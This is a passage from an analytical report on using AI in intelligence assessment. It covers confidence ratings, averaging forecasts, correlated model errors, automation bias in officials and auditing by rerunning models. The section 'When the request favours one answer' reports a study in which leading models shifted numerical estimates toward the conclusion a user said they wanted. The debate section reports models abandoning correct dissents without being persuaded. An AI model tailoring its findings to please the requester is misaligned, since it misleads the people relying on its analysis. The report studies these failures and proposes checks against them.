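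The wording of a model's answer affects its readers too. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. People overestimated how often the models were right, and trusted longer explanations more even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal probabilities, with phrases such as "I am not sure", people's estimates became more accurate. This is encouraging because a model's internal probabilities sometimes contain useful information about uncertainty that its ordinary prose leaves out.

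### Reducing a model to one rating

The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which published the study by Hughes and colleagues, has proposed a way to fit such numbers into British assessments. Analysts would start with technical facts about a model, including its error rates, its precision (the share of detections that are right), its recall (the share of launchers it finds), and where the model and its training data came from. They would reduce these to the model's accuracy and historic consistency, then combine the two into one "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would help them choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and write the statement that goes with the Analytical Confidence Rating.

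This proposal has a lot in its favour. Ministers won't study recall at different thresholds, and one official told the researchers that a report has "gone wrong" if reading it takes any special skill. The proposal makes an analyst responsible for examining the model before anyone relies on it. It also keeps the analyst's judgement between the score and the leader, so the 95 per cent score would not simply become "almost certain". Hughes and colleagues would keep the technical detail available on request, perhaps in an annex.

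But the rating would drop the distinction that matters most in the launcher example. The detector is 95 per cent accurate in the field and its performance might be steady from month to month, so it could earn a high rating while most of its detections were false. Consistency is also weak reassurance, because a detector that mistakes the same crane for a launcher every day is consistent. Facts about the origin of training data don't belong on a scale of accuracy. If every training image came from another country's desert bases, a leader needs to be told that in words.

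An analyst could also count the same weakness twice, because the rating would feed into both the likelihood and the analytic confidence. If the model makes many mistakes, the analyst might change "likely" to "realistic possibility" and then lower the confidence from moderate to low for the same reason. A minister who sees both would discount the warning more than it deserves. The National Intelligence University's history makes a similar criticism of existing practice, in which the same factors shape both measures.

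Hughes and colleagues don't give a formula for the rating, and it would be hard to write one. Analysts would need to know the model's error rates on recent images from the region, the threshold the operators had set, and roughly how common launchers were there at the time. They would also need to know whether the model tends to go wrong in the same circumstances as their other sources, since a decoy that looks real in a satellite image may also deceive an agent.

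A model will have only a short track record on the events leaders worry about most. Suppose a model is meant to warn that Country A is dispersing its missiles. Country A has done so twice a year for ten years, and all twenty of the model's warnings were right. A model that is right only 86 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting twenty in a row, so the record can't rule out an error rate of one in seven. Twenty peacetime exercises would also reveal little about how the model performs in a war, when Country A would be trying to hide.

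An analyst could leave out the rating and state the facts it would have summarised: "The detector flagged one object as a launcher. In this region, about 15 in every 100 such detections are correct. No one has yet examined the image." That takes about ten seconds to read aloud, and after hearing the last sentence, the president could order someone to examine the image.

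## What happens to dissent when a machine combines the evidence?

When several analysts or models estimate how likely an event is, a computer can average their answers into one number. The average is often more accurate than a typical individual estimate, but it doesn't show whether anyone disagreed.

### What a dissent adds to a range

Suppose the assessment on Country A put the chance of a missile move at "between 20 and 80 per cent". A leader would learn that the estimate was uncertain, but not why. Cloud might have hidden the garrisons, leaving all the analysts unsure. Or the analysts might disagree, with half fairly sure that a move was coming and half fairly sure that it wasn't.

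A recorded dissent shows the leader who disagrees and about what. If the defence ministry's analysts disagree about the fuel trucks, the leader can ask whether they understand military exercises better than the assessment's main writers do, and can see that the date of the yearly exercise might settle the argument. The most useful fact about the 2002 dissent on Iraq's aluminium tubes was that it came from the department that built centrifuges, and a range of percentages could not have conveyed that.

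Suppose five analysts each estimate the chance of a move. Three say 20 per cent and two say 80. The average is 44 per cent, which none of them said. The average would be the same if all five had said 44. The median, another common way to combine estimates, is 20 per cent, however high the other two estimates are.

Perhaps the three analysts at 20 per cent think the yearly exercise is going ahead, and the two at 80 have heard that the army cancelled it. The embassy's defence attaché might find out with a phone call. If the exercise is on, the higher estimates should fall towards 20, and if it is off, the lower ones should rise towards 80. Either answer would move the best estimate far from 44, but a leader who saw only the 44 would have no reason to ask for the call.

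### The case for averaging

Researchers often score a forecast by its squared error. They count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract that from the forecast, and square the result. For any group of forecasts:

error of the average = average error − disagreement

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average, which is about 0.09 in the example. It can't be negative, so the group's average always does at least as well as its members do on average. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

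| | Missiles move | Missiles stay |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a 20% estimate | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Error of an 80% estimate | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average error of the five analysts | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Error of the 44% average | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The average of the analysts' estimates is more accurate than the typical analyst's estimate, whatever the outcome. It is much less accurate than the estimates of the analysts who turn out to be right, but nobody knows in advance who they are. Averaging helps most when the analysts disagree most, so an agency that wants accurate averages needs people who see things differently.

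Experiments partly support the theory. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, asked people to date historical events, forecast football results and guess strangers' weights. Combining intuitive answers with carefully reasoned ones gave the most accurate estimates in all three studies. Averaging can work for language models too. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, although the study used only 31 questions.

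Douven's own experiment used fifteen models and 254 questions from a prediction market. A formula that learned how much weight to give each model produced the best results, beating every individual model and the simple averages. But Douven found that some models' apparent skill came from hindsight, because their training data could include the outcomes. The large commercial models' lead over small ones fell from 36 per cent to 9 per cent on questions settled after all the models' training had ended. An agency that set its weights by testing models on famous past crises could also mistake hindsight for skill.

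An agency can give a leader both the average and the separate estimates, so accuracy and visible disagreement need not conflict. They conflict if the leader simply backs one side. Suppose a missile move is equally likely to happen or not. By the errors in the table, a leader who adopts one side's estimate must pick the right side at least 64 per cent of the time to beat the average. A leader who picks the more welcome answer will probably fall short of that, but one who has heard back from the attaché should easily exceed it. The average is the better guide for hundreds of routine forecasts that nobody has time to investigate, while visible dissent is more useful on the few questions a leader can help settle.

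### Criteria for a test, but no results

Two of ODNI's nine tradecraft standards require analysts to separate evidence from judgement and to consider alternatives. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what an AI tool would have to do to meet them. McMahon was a senior US government analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center.

In his example, a surveillance team sees a suspected spy drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. A tool should report those facts, with citations, and not just write that the suspect drove "evasively". It may add that people can drive this way to detect surveillance, if it cites a source. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool must change its conclusion. Any alternative explanation it gives must be plausible, and it must explain why that explanation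 is less persuasive than the main one.

McMahon chose these two standards because they suited basic testing with a simple tool and sample data. He mentions a recommended experiment but reports no results, so his paper shows what a test might measure but not how well any model would perform. A tool could also meet all his criteria and still lose a dissent, because a dissent is a view that someone holds and will defend, rather than an alternative explanation that someone ought to consider.

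*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested models on datasets made for intelligence analysis. The models summarised well but struggled to propose connections that the documents did not state. One speculative answer treated two people as one because their names were similar.

The nearest later test appears to be *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which covers the work of analysts who study computer attacks, from sorting articles to drafting a report. According to the review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), models sorted articles adequately, but none drafted reports on who was behind a complex attack to a standard that analysts would accept. The criteria included whether the stated confidence was appropriate. Extra software built around the models raised their scores considerably, but GPT-4o, itself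 a language model, assigned those scores. Neither test measured whether a model preserves dissent.

### When the request favours one answer

The wording of a request may also lead a model to suppress a doubt. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, created records for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which had merged. They built in price rises of 7 to 10 per cent in three of the six departments and none in the others. By the end of the period, the average rise across all departments was about 4.2 per cent, but a sound, simple analysis would find about 2 per cent because the rises were gradual.

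Allen and Peterson gave the data to fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that" and named a conclusion, either that prices rose or that they did not. Allen and Peterson ran each combination of model and request 30 times, or 15 for Google's models, then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 answers.

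The best-performing models generally raised their estimates when asked to show a rise and moved them towards zero when asked to show no rise. The shift towards zero was especially strong for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were also among the most accurate models when the request was neutral. Allen and Peterson present the shifts in charts without listing a figure for each model, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size.

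A biased request can also lead a model to a real pattern that it misses when asked neutrally, just as a lawyer may find evidence by looking only for what helps the client. Very few answers allowed for the gradual rise in prices, which was the better method, and those that did came disproportionately from the leading models when asked to show a rise.

It's also debatable whether the models did anything wrong. "I want to show that" sounds like a request to make a case, and a junior human analyst might comply too, but the study didn't compare the models with people. Allen and Peterson fairly reply that a model can present a finding sympathetically without changing its estimate. They don't claim that the same pattern holds for unstructured judgements, which make up much of intelligence work. All fourteen models are also old by late 2026.

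A reader can't tell from the result that the request pushed the system towards it. If a minister's adviser types "show that Country A is preparing to move its missiles", the minister may receive what looks like a neutral analysis. Allen and Peterson suggest putting the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. The evidence is the same each time, so if the answers differ more than they do when someone repeats the same request, the wording is responsible. An agency could run this check in minutes, and should also keep the wording of the original request with the answer.

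### Do different models make different mistakes?

An agency could try to produce disagreement by asking several models the same question, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

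Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the formula is:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven developers, and the main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models like them could not raise that figure above 2.6. Kohli's figures for human annotators were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. A leader who hears that nine models agree is in much the same position as one who receives a single agent's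 story by several routes.

Some measures exaggerate the problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. But two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes. Kim and colleagues' and Kohli's results are better evidence.

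Choosing models from different companies does not reliably make their judgments independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checking model from another family was no more independent than one from the same family. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable in a group of forecasting models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but removing it worsened the group's forecasts most because its forecasts differed more from the others'. Their test covered only 113 questions, but it suggests that an agency should choose models by comparing their past mistakes.

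A majority vote can discard the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, no doubt partly by luck, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent. An analyst who saw only the majority's answer would not know that a minority had a different answer worth checking.

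### Debate can remove the warning

Some developers have models discuss their answers before voting. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether pieces of computer code were correct. The models first judged separately, and close votes were less reliable. The panel was right on 65 per cent of the four-to-three votes and 86 per cent of the rest.

Each model then received the others' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. On the 291 pieces of code that Shu could follow throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 40 to 95 per cent after one round. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented from about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous.

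Better arguments explained little of the rise in unanimity. Asking the models to look again, without showing them the others' views, produced about 80 per cent of it. The 291 cases were easier than average, and code differs from intelligence because someone can run it to find out whether it works. But an agency can remedy the problem with almost no effort by saving every model's first answer before any discussion and showing the analyst the original vote. It could do the same for human analysts, who may also drop a doubt during the long negotiation over an Estimate's text.

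### Assigning a model to disagree

An agency could instead use a model to argue against the main judgement. Unlike a colleague, a model has no career to protect and can write the brief in minutes. It may also find a report that analysts overlooked.

The existence of a dissenting brief is not evidence that a judgement is wrong, though, if a model was told to write it. Suppose human analysts dissent from 60 per cent of the judgements that prove wrong and 20 per cent of those that prove right. A dissent then triples the odds that a judgement is wrong. A model told to disagree does so every time, so the odds stay the same until someone checks its arguments. A leader who can't tell an assigned brief from a real dissent may hold back because of an objection that nobody believes, or learn to ignore all objections.

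Allen and Peterson's results point to another danger, that a model told to reach a particular conclusion may change its estimates as well as its emphasis. The brief should therefore carry a label stating that its position was assigned, and an analyst should check its facts before it goes to a leader.

Agencies should also test whether these briefs improve judgements. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises American agencies for their unscientific approach to structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step methods meant to counter analysts' biases. It argues that it is probably wrong to assume an imperfect technique is better than nothing. An agency could give one group of analysts a set of draft forecasts with machine-written objections, give another group the drafts alone, and compare the accuracy of their final forecasts.

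An analyst can also turn a machine-generated objection into a real dissent by investigating it and taking responsibility for it. The assessment might then read: "One of our imagery analysts disagrees. She compared this week's photographs with last year's, found the same trucks at the same two garrisons, and puts the chance of a move at 30 per cent." The leader can call her in and ask what would change her mind.

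## Do decision-makers question AI-derived intelligence more or less?

Leaders may question a judgement too little or too much when a machine helped to produce it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting a machine's advice more readily than its record justifies, and algorithm aversion for rejecting the advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable. Researchers have looked for both mainly in soldiers and members of the public, but one British study presented AI-derived intelligence to senior officials.

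### A fictional threat to an election

Hughes and colleagues did their research between June 2023 and January 2024. They spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews or focus groups. On 24 January 2024 they held a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from various government departments and agencies discussed an invented scenario about election security. The officials had to consider assessments based on the output of a fictional but technically plausible classifier, which is software that sorts items into categories.

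The officials scrutinised the AI-derived claims much more than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose workings they could not interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could understand. A minority asked for technical details, such as the model's past performance, training and testing. The group would let the classifier's output trigger an investigation or guide the search for more information, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

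They also trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) similarly advises military commanders to give extra scrutiny to predictions about people, because human decisions are harder to observe and model than the weather, which forecasters can reliably predict only about a week ahead. This rule is sensible, but it could make leaders too relaxed about claims that something has happened, which can also be wrong. Only 15 per cent of the launcher detector's warnings were right, even though its task was simply to identify objects in photographs.

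Officials who scrutinised AI-derived intelligence heavily did not always ask good questions about it. One admitted knowing very little about AI and said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Those with technical expertise led the conversation, which left the others out of parts of it. An official who distrusts everything a model produces learns no more about a particular warning than one who believes it all. Bundy and McNamara were useful sceptics in 1962 because their doubts led them to ask specific questions.

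The exercise is the most direct evidence on the subject, but it involved only 16 people and one scenario. Hughes and colleagues describe what the group did without counting individual responses. They compared the officials' scrutiny with what is usual for other intelligence, and had no second group that received the same claim from a human source. The officials knew that the claim came from AI. They also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than in their normal work. The fieldwork ended in January 2024, and many officials have probably used AI much more since then.

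### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Experiments can give firmer numbers, though on simpler decisions. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds, then ten real ones with a limit of seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it.

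The researchers told people either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. They randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time under both descriptions.

People with the least background in AI switched their answers in about 20 per cent of rounds with AI advice. The estimate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate it, and that people who know more learn its limits. The estimate for those with the most background is probably based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

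Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. On average, people got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser who claimed to know better.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The figures below cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

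| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds right | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed the AI, in rounds where it was wrong (estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The two rows on wrong advice describe the same behaviour, but one covers all rounds and the other covers only those in which the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in about half the rounds, so the rate for those rounds alone is roughly double. On that measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice.

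Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military training and classes on AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, and they took the test three years after the public did, by which time chatbots had become common.

The 45 per cent figures may include many people who did not distrust the AI's advice, so they may be weaker evidence than they seem for Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 702 members of the public did 3,510 easy rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of all their rounds. That would make about 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice, very close to the 1,592 in the table. The table's count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, people who were right at first, received matching advice and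 kept their answer were counted as having rejected good advice.

If so, the figures for bad advice understate how persuasive it was, because people who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that people may keep their own answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible in real life, but the label in the experiment meant nothing, and the cadets had no way to discover this. The British officials also wanted a formal scheme to approve models. Such a scheme could usefully reassure leaders, or it could lead them to stop asking whether the tests resembled the situation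 they faced.

Both experiments measured whether people changed their minds when an adviser disagreed with them. They could not detect automation bias when the adviser agrees, which may matter more to leaders. A president who already expects an attack may become more certain and ask fewer questions after reading an AI-derived warning of one. The experiments also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system gave no alert.

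### Soldiers who distrust the machine

A study of people closer to real military decisions found more distrust of AI than trust. It included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers closely replicated an AI system that the military uses in targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

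The Israeli result is important because its participants and system were much more realistic than those in the aircraft test. It also fits the British exercise, where officials wanted reasons they could interpret. Still, a minister reading an assessment has a different job from a soldier considering a proposed target. A minister who rejects a warning of attack may not get another, whereas the soldier can often wait for the next target.

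Surveys of more senior people suggest the same, but they don't measure how those people behave. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko describes a conjoint experiment from October 2023, in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges judged descriptions of hypothetical AI systems whose features varied. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features, so they did not simply accept or reject AI. In *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko also reported that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power.

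In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran survey experiments on American national security practitioners. According to a Cato Institute summary, the use of AI by friendly or rival forces significantly affected the practitioners' decisions in a crisis between states. This suggests that experienced officials care whether AI was involved, but it doesn't suggest that they ask better questions about it.

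Both relying too much on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output have contributed to fatal accidents. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths, partly because crews customarily relied on the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error on the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement.

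### What senior officers do with uncertainty

Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with AI. For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior Norwegian users of military intelligence, most of them brigadiers or above, or their equivalents. All had long experience of making decisions, including in NATO or coalition operations. The researchers also spoke to eight Norwegian analysts.

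All the interviewees found uncertainty hard to grasp as a concept. None could give an example of anyone classifying the uncertainties in a problem, weighing them and combining them to see which mattered most. Most of the officers preferred words such as "likely" to numbers. They found analytic confidence opaque, and one complained that analysts lacked discipline in how they arrived at it and explained it. Several also thought analysts gave them too many facts and were reluctant to predict.

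A model's numerical confidence score may not help some decision-makers. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence given to Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson struggled to understand key statistics and charts during the pandemic, even though he had scientific advisers to explain them.

The officers were much clearer about what they wanted. Both they and the analysts thought it important to know whether more collection and analysis would reduce the uncertainty enough to change the decision. Otherwise, a commander may lose an opportunity while waiting for information that makes no difference. If time allowed, most of the officers also wanted several possible explanations or scenarios, each with its own likelihood and confidence. They usually saw only the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. One officer called considering several possibilities a moral obligation "if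 time and resources permit".

These ten people's accounts suggest that senior readers want to question intelligence. But the accounts describe what people say they would like, and an officer who asks for four scenarios in an interview may read only the first during a war.

### Less time, fewer experts and familiar tools

The British officials could question the classifier fairly easily. A technical expert was in the room to answer them, the published account mentions no deadline, and the tool was new to them. In a real crisis, officials might have no expert present, have little time, and already be used to the tool.

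| Change in a crisis | Closest evidence | Tested separately in these studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Less time | People switched more in harder aircraft rounds | No |
| Fewer experts present | British officials called an expert essential | No |
| More familiar tools | People with a middling AI background switched most | Only by comparing different people |
| Higher stakes | Israeli personnel distrusted AI more when collateral damage was high | Yes, for targeting |

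The aircraft experiments come closest to testing time pressure. In the harder rounds, people switched 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice and 4.1 points more often after human advice. Those rounds had tighter time limits, but their pictures also hid more of the aircraft and they always came last, so people may have relied on the adviser because they were rushed, could see less or were tired. The similar increase for human advice suggests that difficulty makes people depend more on any adviser, not just on AI.

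A leader in a hurry could also become more suspicious. Hughes and colleagues point out that checking an AI's output by hand can use up the time the AI saved. A president with ten minutes must therefore decide without the corroboration that the British officials demanded. He might accept the warning, ignore it or choose a limited precaution, and the experiments give little indication of which is most likely.

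The absence of experts probably does more harm than the lack of time, because it affects whether questions get answered. One official in the exercise could not imagine making a policy decision without expert discussion of the model beforehand. Hughes and colleagues propose short, optional briefings just before important meetings. This would work for a scheduled cabinet meeting, but an expert would have to be on call in case a warning came overnight.

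Decision-makers will probably question AI-derived intelligence less as they become familiar with AI. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to demand less reassurance as AI becomes part of daily life, and think the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. This is a concern because a 2016 research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Leaders may therefore be less likely to question a fusion model's mistake if the model has been right every day for a year.

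Probasco and colleagues add that a system that converses in ordinary language encourages users to think of it as something like a human companion. They worry that users will then rely on it for tasks on which nobody has tested it. A minister who has used a chatbot to draft speeches for two years may feel she knows how reliable it is, but she has learned very little about how it handles hearsay from a missile force.

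Knowledge of AI, as distinct from habit, may help people use its advice well. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who lacked confidence in their own ability used the AI's advice with nearly 70 per cent accuracy if they had a stronger background in AI, compared with about 50 per cent if they had a weaker one. This compares different people, so it doesn't prove that a course would have the same effect on a minister, but it modestly supports teaching leaders when a model is likely to fail.

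The effect of higher stakes is harder to predict than the Israeli results suggest. Collateral damage is a reason not to strike, so distrusting the AI was also the cautious choice. If a model warns that Country A is about to launch its missiles, either believing or ignoring the warning could be disastrous. A frightened leader could demand more evidence or decide the danger is too great to wait for it.

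### Too much doubt or too little?

Current evidence gives more support to the worry that leaders will doubt a claim too much when they know it came from AI than to the worry that they will doubt it too little. The only senior officials in these studies who handled AI-derived intelligence were unusually sceptical of it, and the Israeli military personnel were sceptical in a realistic test. This support is moderate at best, because it depends on one small exercise and on decisions about targets. The cadets' apparent rejection of good advice is weaker evidence than it seems.

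Such doubt could lead officials to dismiss a correct warning, or a correct reassurance, only because it came from a model.

The evidence that people question AI too little is substantial, but it is weaker for leaders than for others. Wrong advice misled young members of the public in at least 18 per cent of the rounds where they received it, even though they could have checked the picture themselves. In the Iran war, some American military staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. The British officials were sceptical of an unfamiliar tool when they knew that AI was involved and had an expert to consult. Their scepticism may not extend to a tired leader who has used the tool for years, or who doesn't know that a model contributed to the assessment.

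Researchers could test this better by giving former ministers and officials a hypothetical crisis. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) designed one in which China blockades Taiwan, to explore how AI might affect decisions at the top of government. Researchers could give several groups a similar scenario and the same intelligence, but tell some that it came from a model and others that it came from an analyst. They could give some groups ten minutes and others a day, and include a mistake that the groups could find by asking the right question. They could then count how many groups found the mistake, and how many rejected the intelligence when it was correct.

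## Could AI-assisted analysis be easier to audit than human analysis?

Investigators usually audit an assessment by reading the drafts and interviewing the analysts who wrote them. Both methods leave gaps, because analysts never write down much of their reasoning and people are poor judges of what influenced them. A computer system can record more of its work, and investigators can run it again. AI could therefore make some assessments easier to audit than those that people write alone.

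### What analysts cannot report

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, collected much of the evidence on how well experts understand their own judgements. In some of the studies, psychologists gave experts from several fields many cases in which the same few facts varied, then used statistics to work out how much weight each fact had carried in their judgements. They also asked the experts how much weight they thought they had given each fact. The experts' estimates often differed from the statistical results. They believed they had balanced many factors, but a few explained most of their judgements.

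Heuer also described an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic with eight experienced horse-racing handicappers. From a list of 88 facts about a horse, each man chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most like to have, then predicted the results of 40 past races four times, using a larger set of facts each time. On average the handicappers were no more accurate with 40 facts than with 5, but all of them became more confident. A handicapper who cited 40 facts to support a prediction would have been sincere, although most of those facts had not improved his accuracy.

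People can also misremember their own judgements. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. When they later asked the same people to recall their estimates, many remembered giving higher odds than they actually had to events that had since happened. Heuer found that intelligence analysts also tended to overestimate how accurate their past judgements had been. An inquiry that interviews analysts a year after a war may therefore hear accounts that make their judgements seem more accurate than they were, even when the analysts are being honest.

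### What a log adds

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI could make analysis easier to audit. According to the paper, finished reports leave out the hypotheses that analysts rejected and the weight they gave to each source, but AI tools could record each step as it happens in a log that others can check.

For the missile warning about Country A, such a log might include the analyst's exact question, the ten reports the system used, the model's version and settings, every draft, and every change the analyst made. If she asked the question four times and kept the most alarming answer, the log would show that. A similar log for the 2002 white paper on Iraq would have shown who deleted "we judge" and when.

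A word processor can keep a history of changes without any AI, and Britain's analysts are already supposed to keep a fully referenced version of each product. A fair comparison should therefore assume good records for both AI-assisted and human analysis. In that case, AI's only remaining advantages are that investigators can rerun it and software can check its drafts in bulk.

The second, smaller advantage is that a program can check every draft against the mechanical parts of ICD 203, the American tradecraft directive, while a human reviewer may have time only for a sample. It can find a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence, a probability term that isn't on the official scale, or a judgement with no endnote. Deciding whether an alternative explanation is plausible takes judgement, and McMahon, who set out how to test AI tools on that standard, reported no results. The Cipher Brief's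 *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns that the standards can turn into box-ticking, and automatic checks might encourage this. An analyst could learn to add one weak alternative to every paper because the software checks for one. The 2002 estimate on Iraq would have passed a check for confidence labels because it included a list of them.

### Taking out one report at a time

Rerunning an analysis lets investigators do something they can hardly do with a person, which is to find out what the judgement would have been without a particular source. Suppose a language model reads ten reports on Country A and puts the chance of a missile move within ten days at 80 per cent. A source-removal test would go like this:

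1. Save the ten reports, the exact wording of the question, the model and its settings.
2. Ask the question twenty times with all ten reports, to see how much the answer varies by itself. Here it ranges from 77 to 83 per cent, with an average of 80.
3. Remove one report, along with any summary or translation of it, and ask another twenty times without telling the model that anything is missing.
4. Put the report back, remove the next one, and repeat until each has been out once.
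5. Compare the averages, then have an analyst read any report whose removal moved the answer by more than the ordinary variation.

The figures below are invented.

| Report removed | Average likelihood | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – |
| Supply officer's account | 35% | −45 |
| Tuesday's satellite images | 71% | −9 |
| Radio traffic | 74% | −6 |
| Defence attaché's note on the yearly exercise | 86% | +6 |
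| Each of the other six | 78–82% | −2 to +2 |

Without one man's account, the judgement falls from the top of "likely" to "unlikely" on the American scale. The account multiplies the model's odds of a move by more than seven. People can dispute that specific figure, and an experienced case officer might say that because the account is hearsay, it should double the odds at most. The test also identified the attaché's note, the only report that noticeably lowered the estimate, which a hurried reader of the summary could have missed.

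The whole test takes 220 runs. At thirty seconds each, running them one after another would take just under two hours, and several computers working at once could finish much sooner. The same test is nearly impossible with people, because an analyst who has read the officer's account can't assess the file as if they hadn't. An agency would need a new analyst for each version of the file, and several for each version to allow for differences between analysts.

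The 35 per cent is the model's answer when it has never heard from the officer. The right answer might be quite different if he turned out to be lying. For example, if Country A had sent him to spread a false alarm, analysts would want to know why. The test can't remove what the model learned in training, such as a general impression that Country A moves its missiles in spring.

Overlapping sources are a more serious weakness. If one of the other reports repeats the officer's story under an ally's codename, removing either copy leaves the other to support the judgement, and the likelihood stays near 80 per cent. Every row of the table would then show a small change, so the warning would seem to rest on broad evidence even though it depended on one man.

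Removing reports in pairs would expose a single source behind two of them, but it would take another 900 runs, and a third report from the same source would hide the problem again. It makes more sense to group the reports that might share an origin and remove each group together, though someone has to suspect the connection first.

### When the second run gives a different answer

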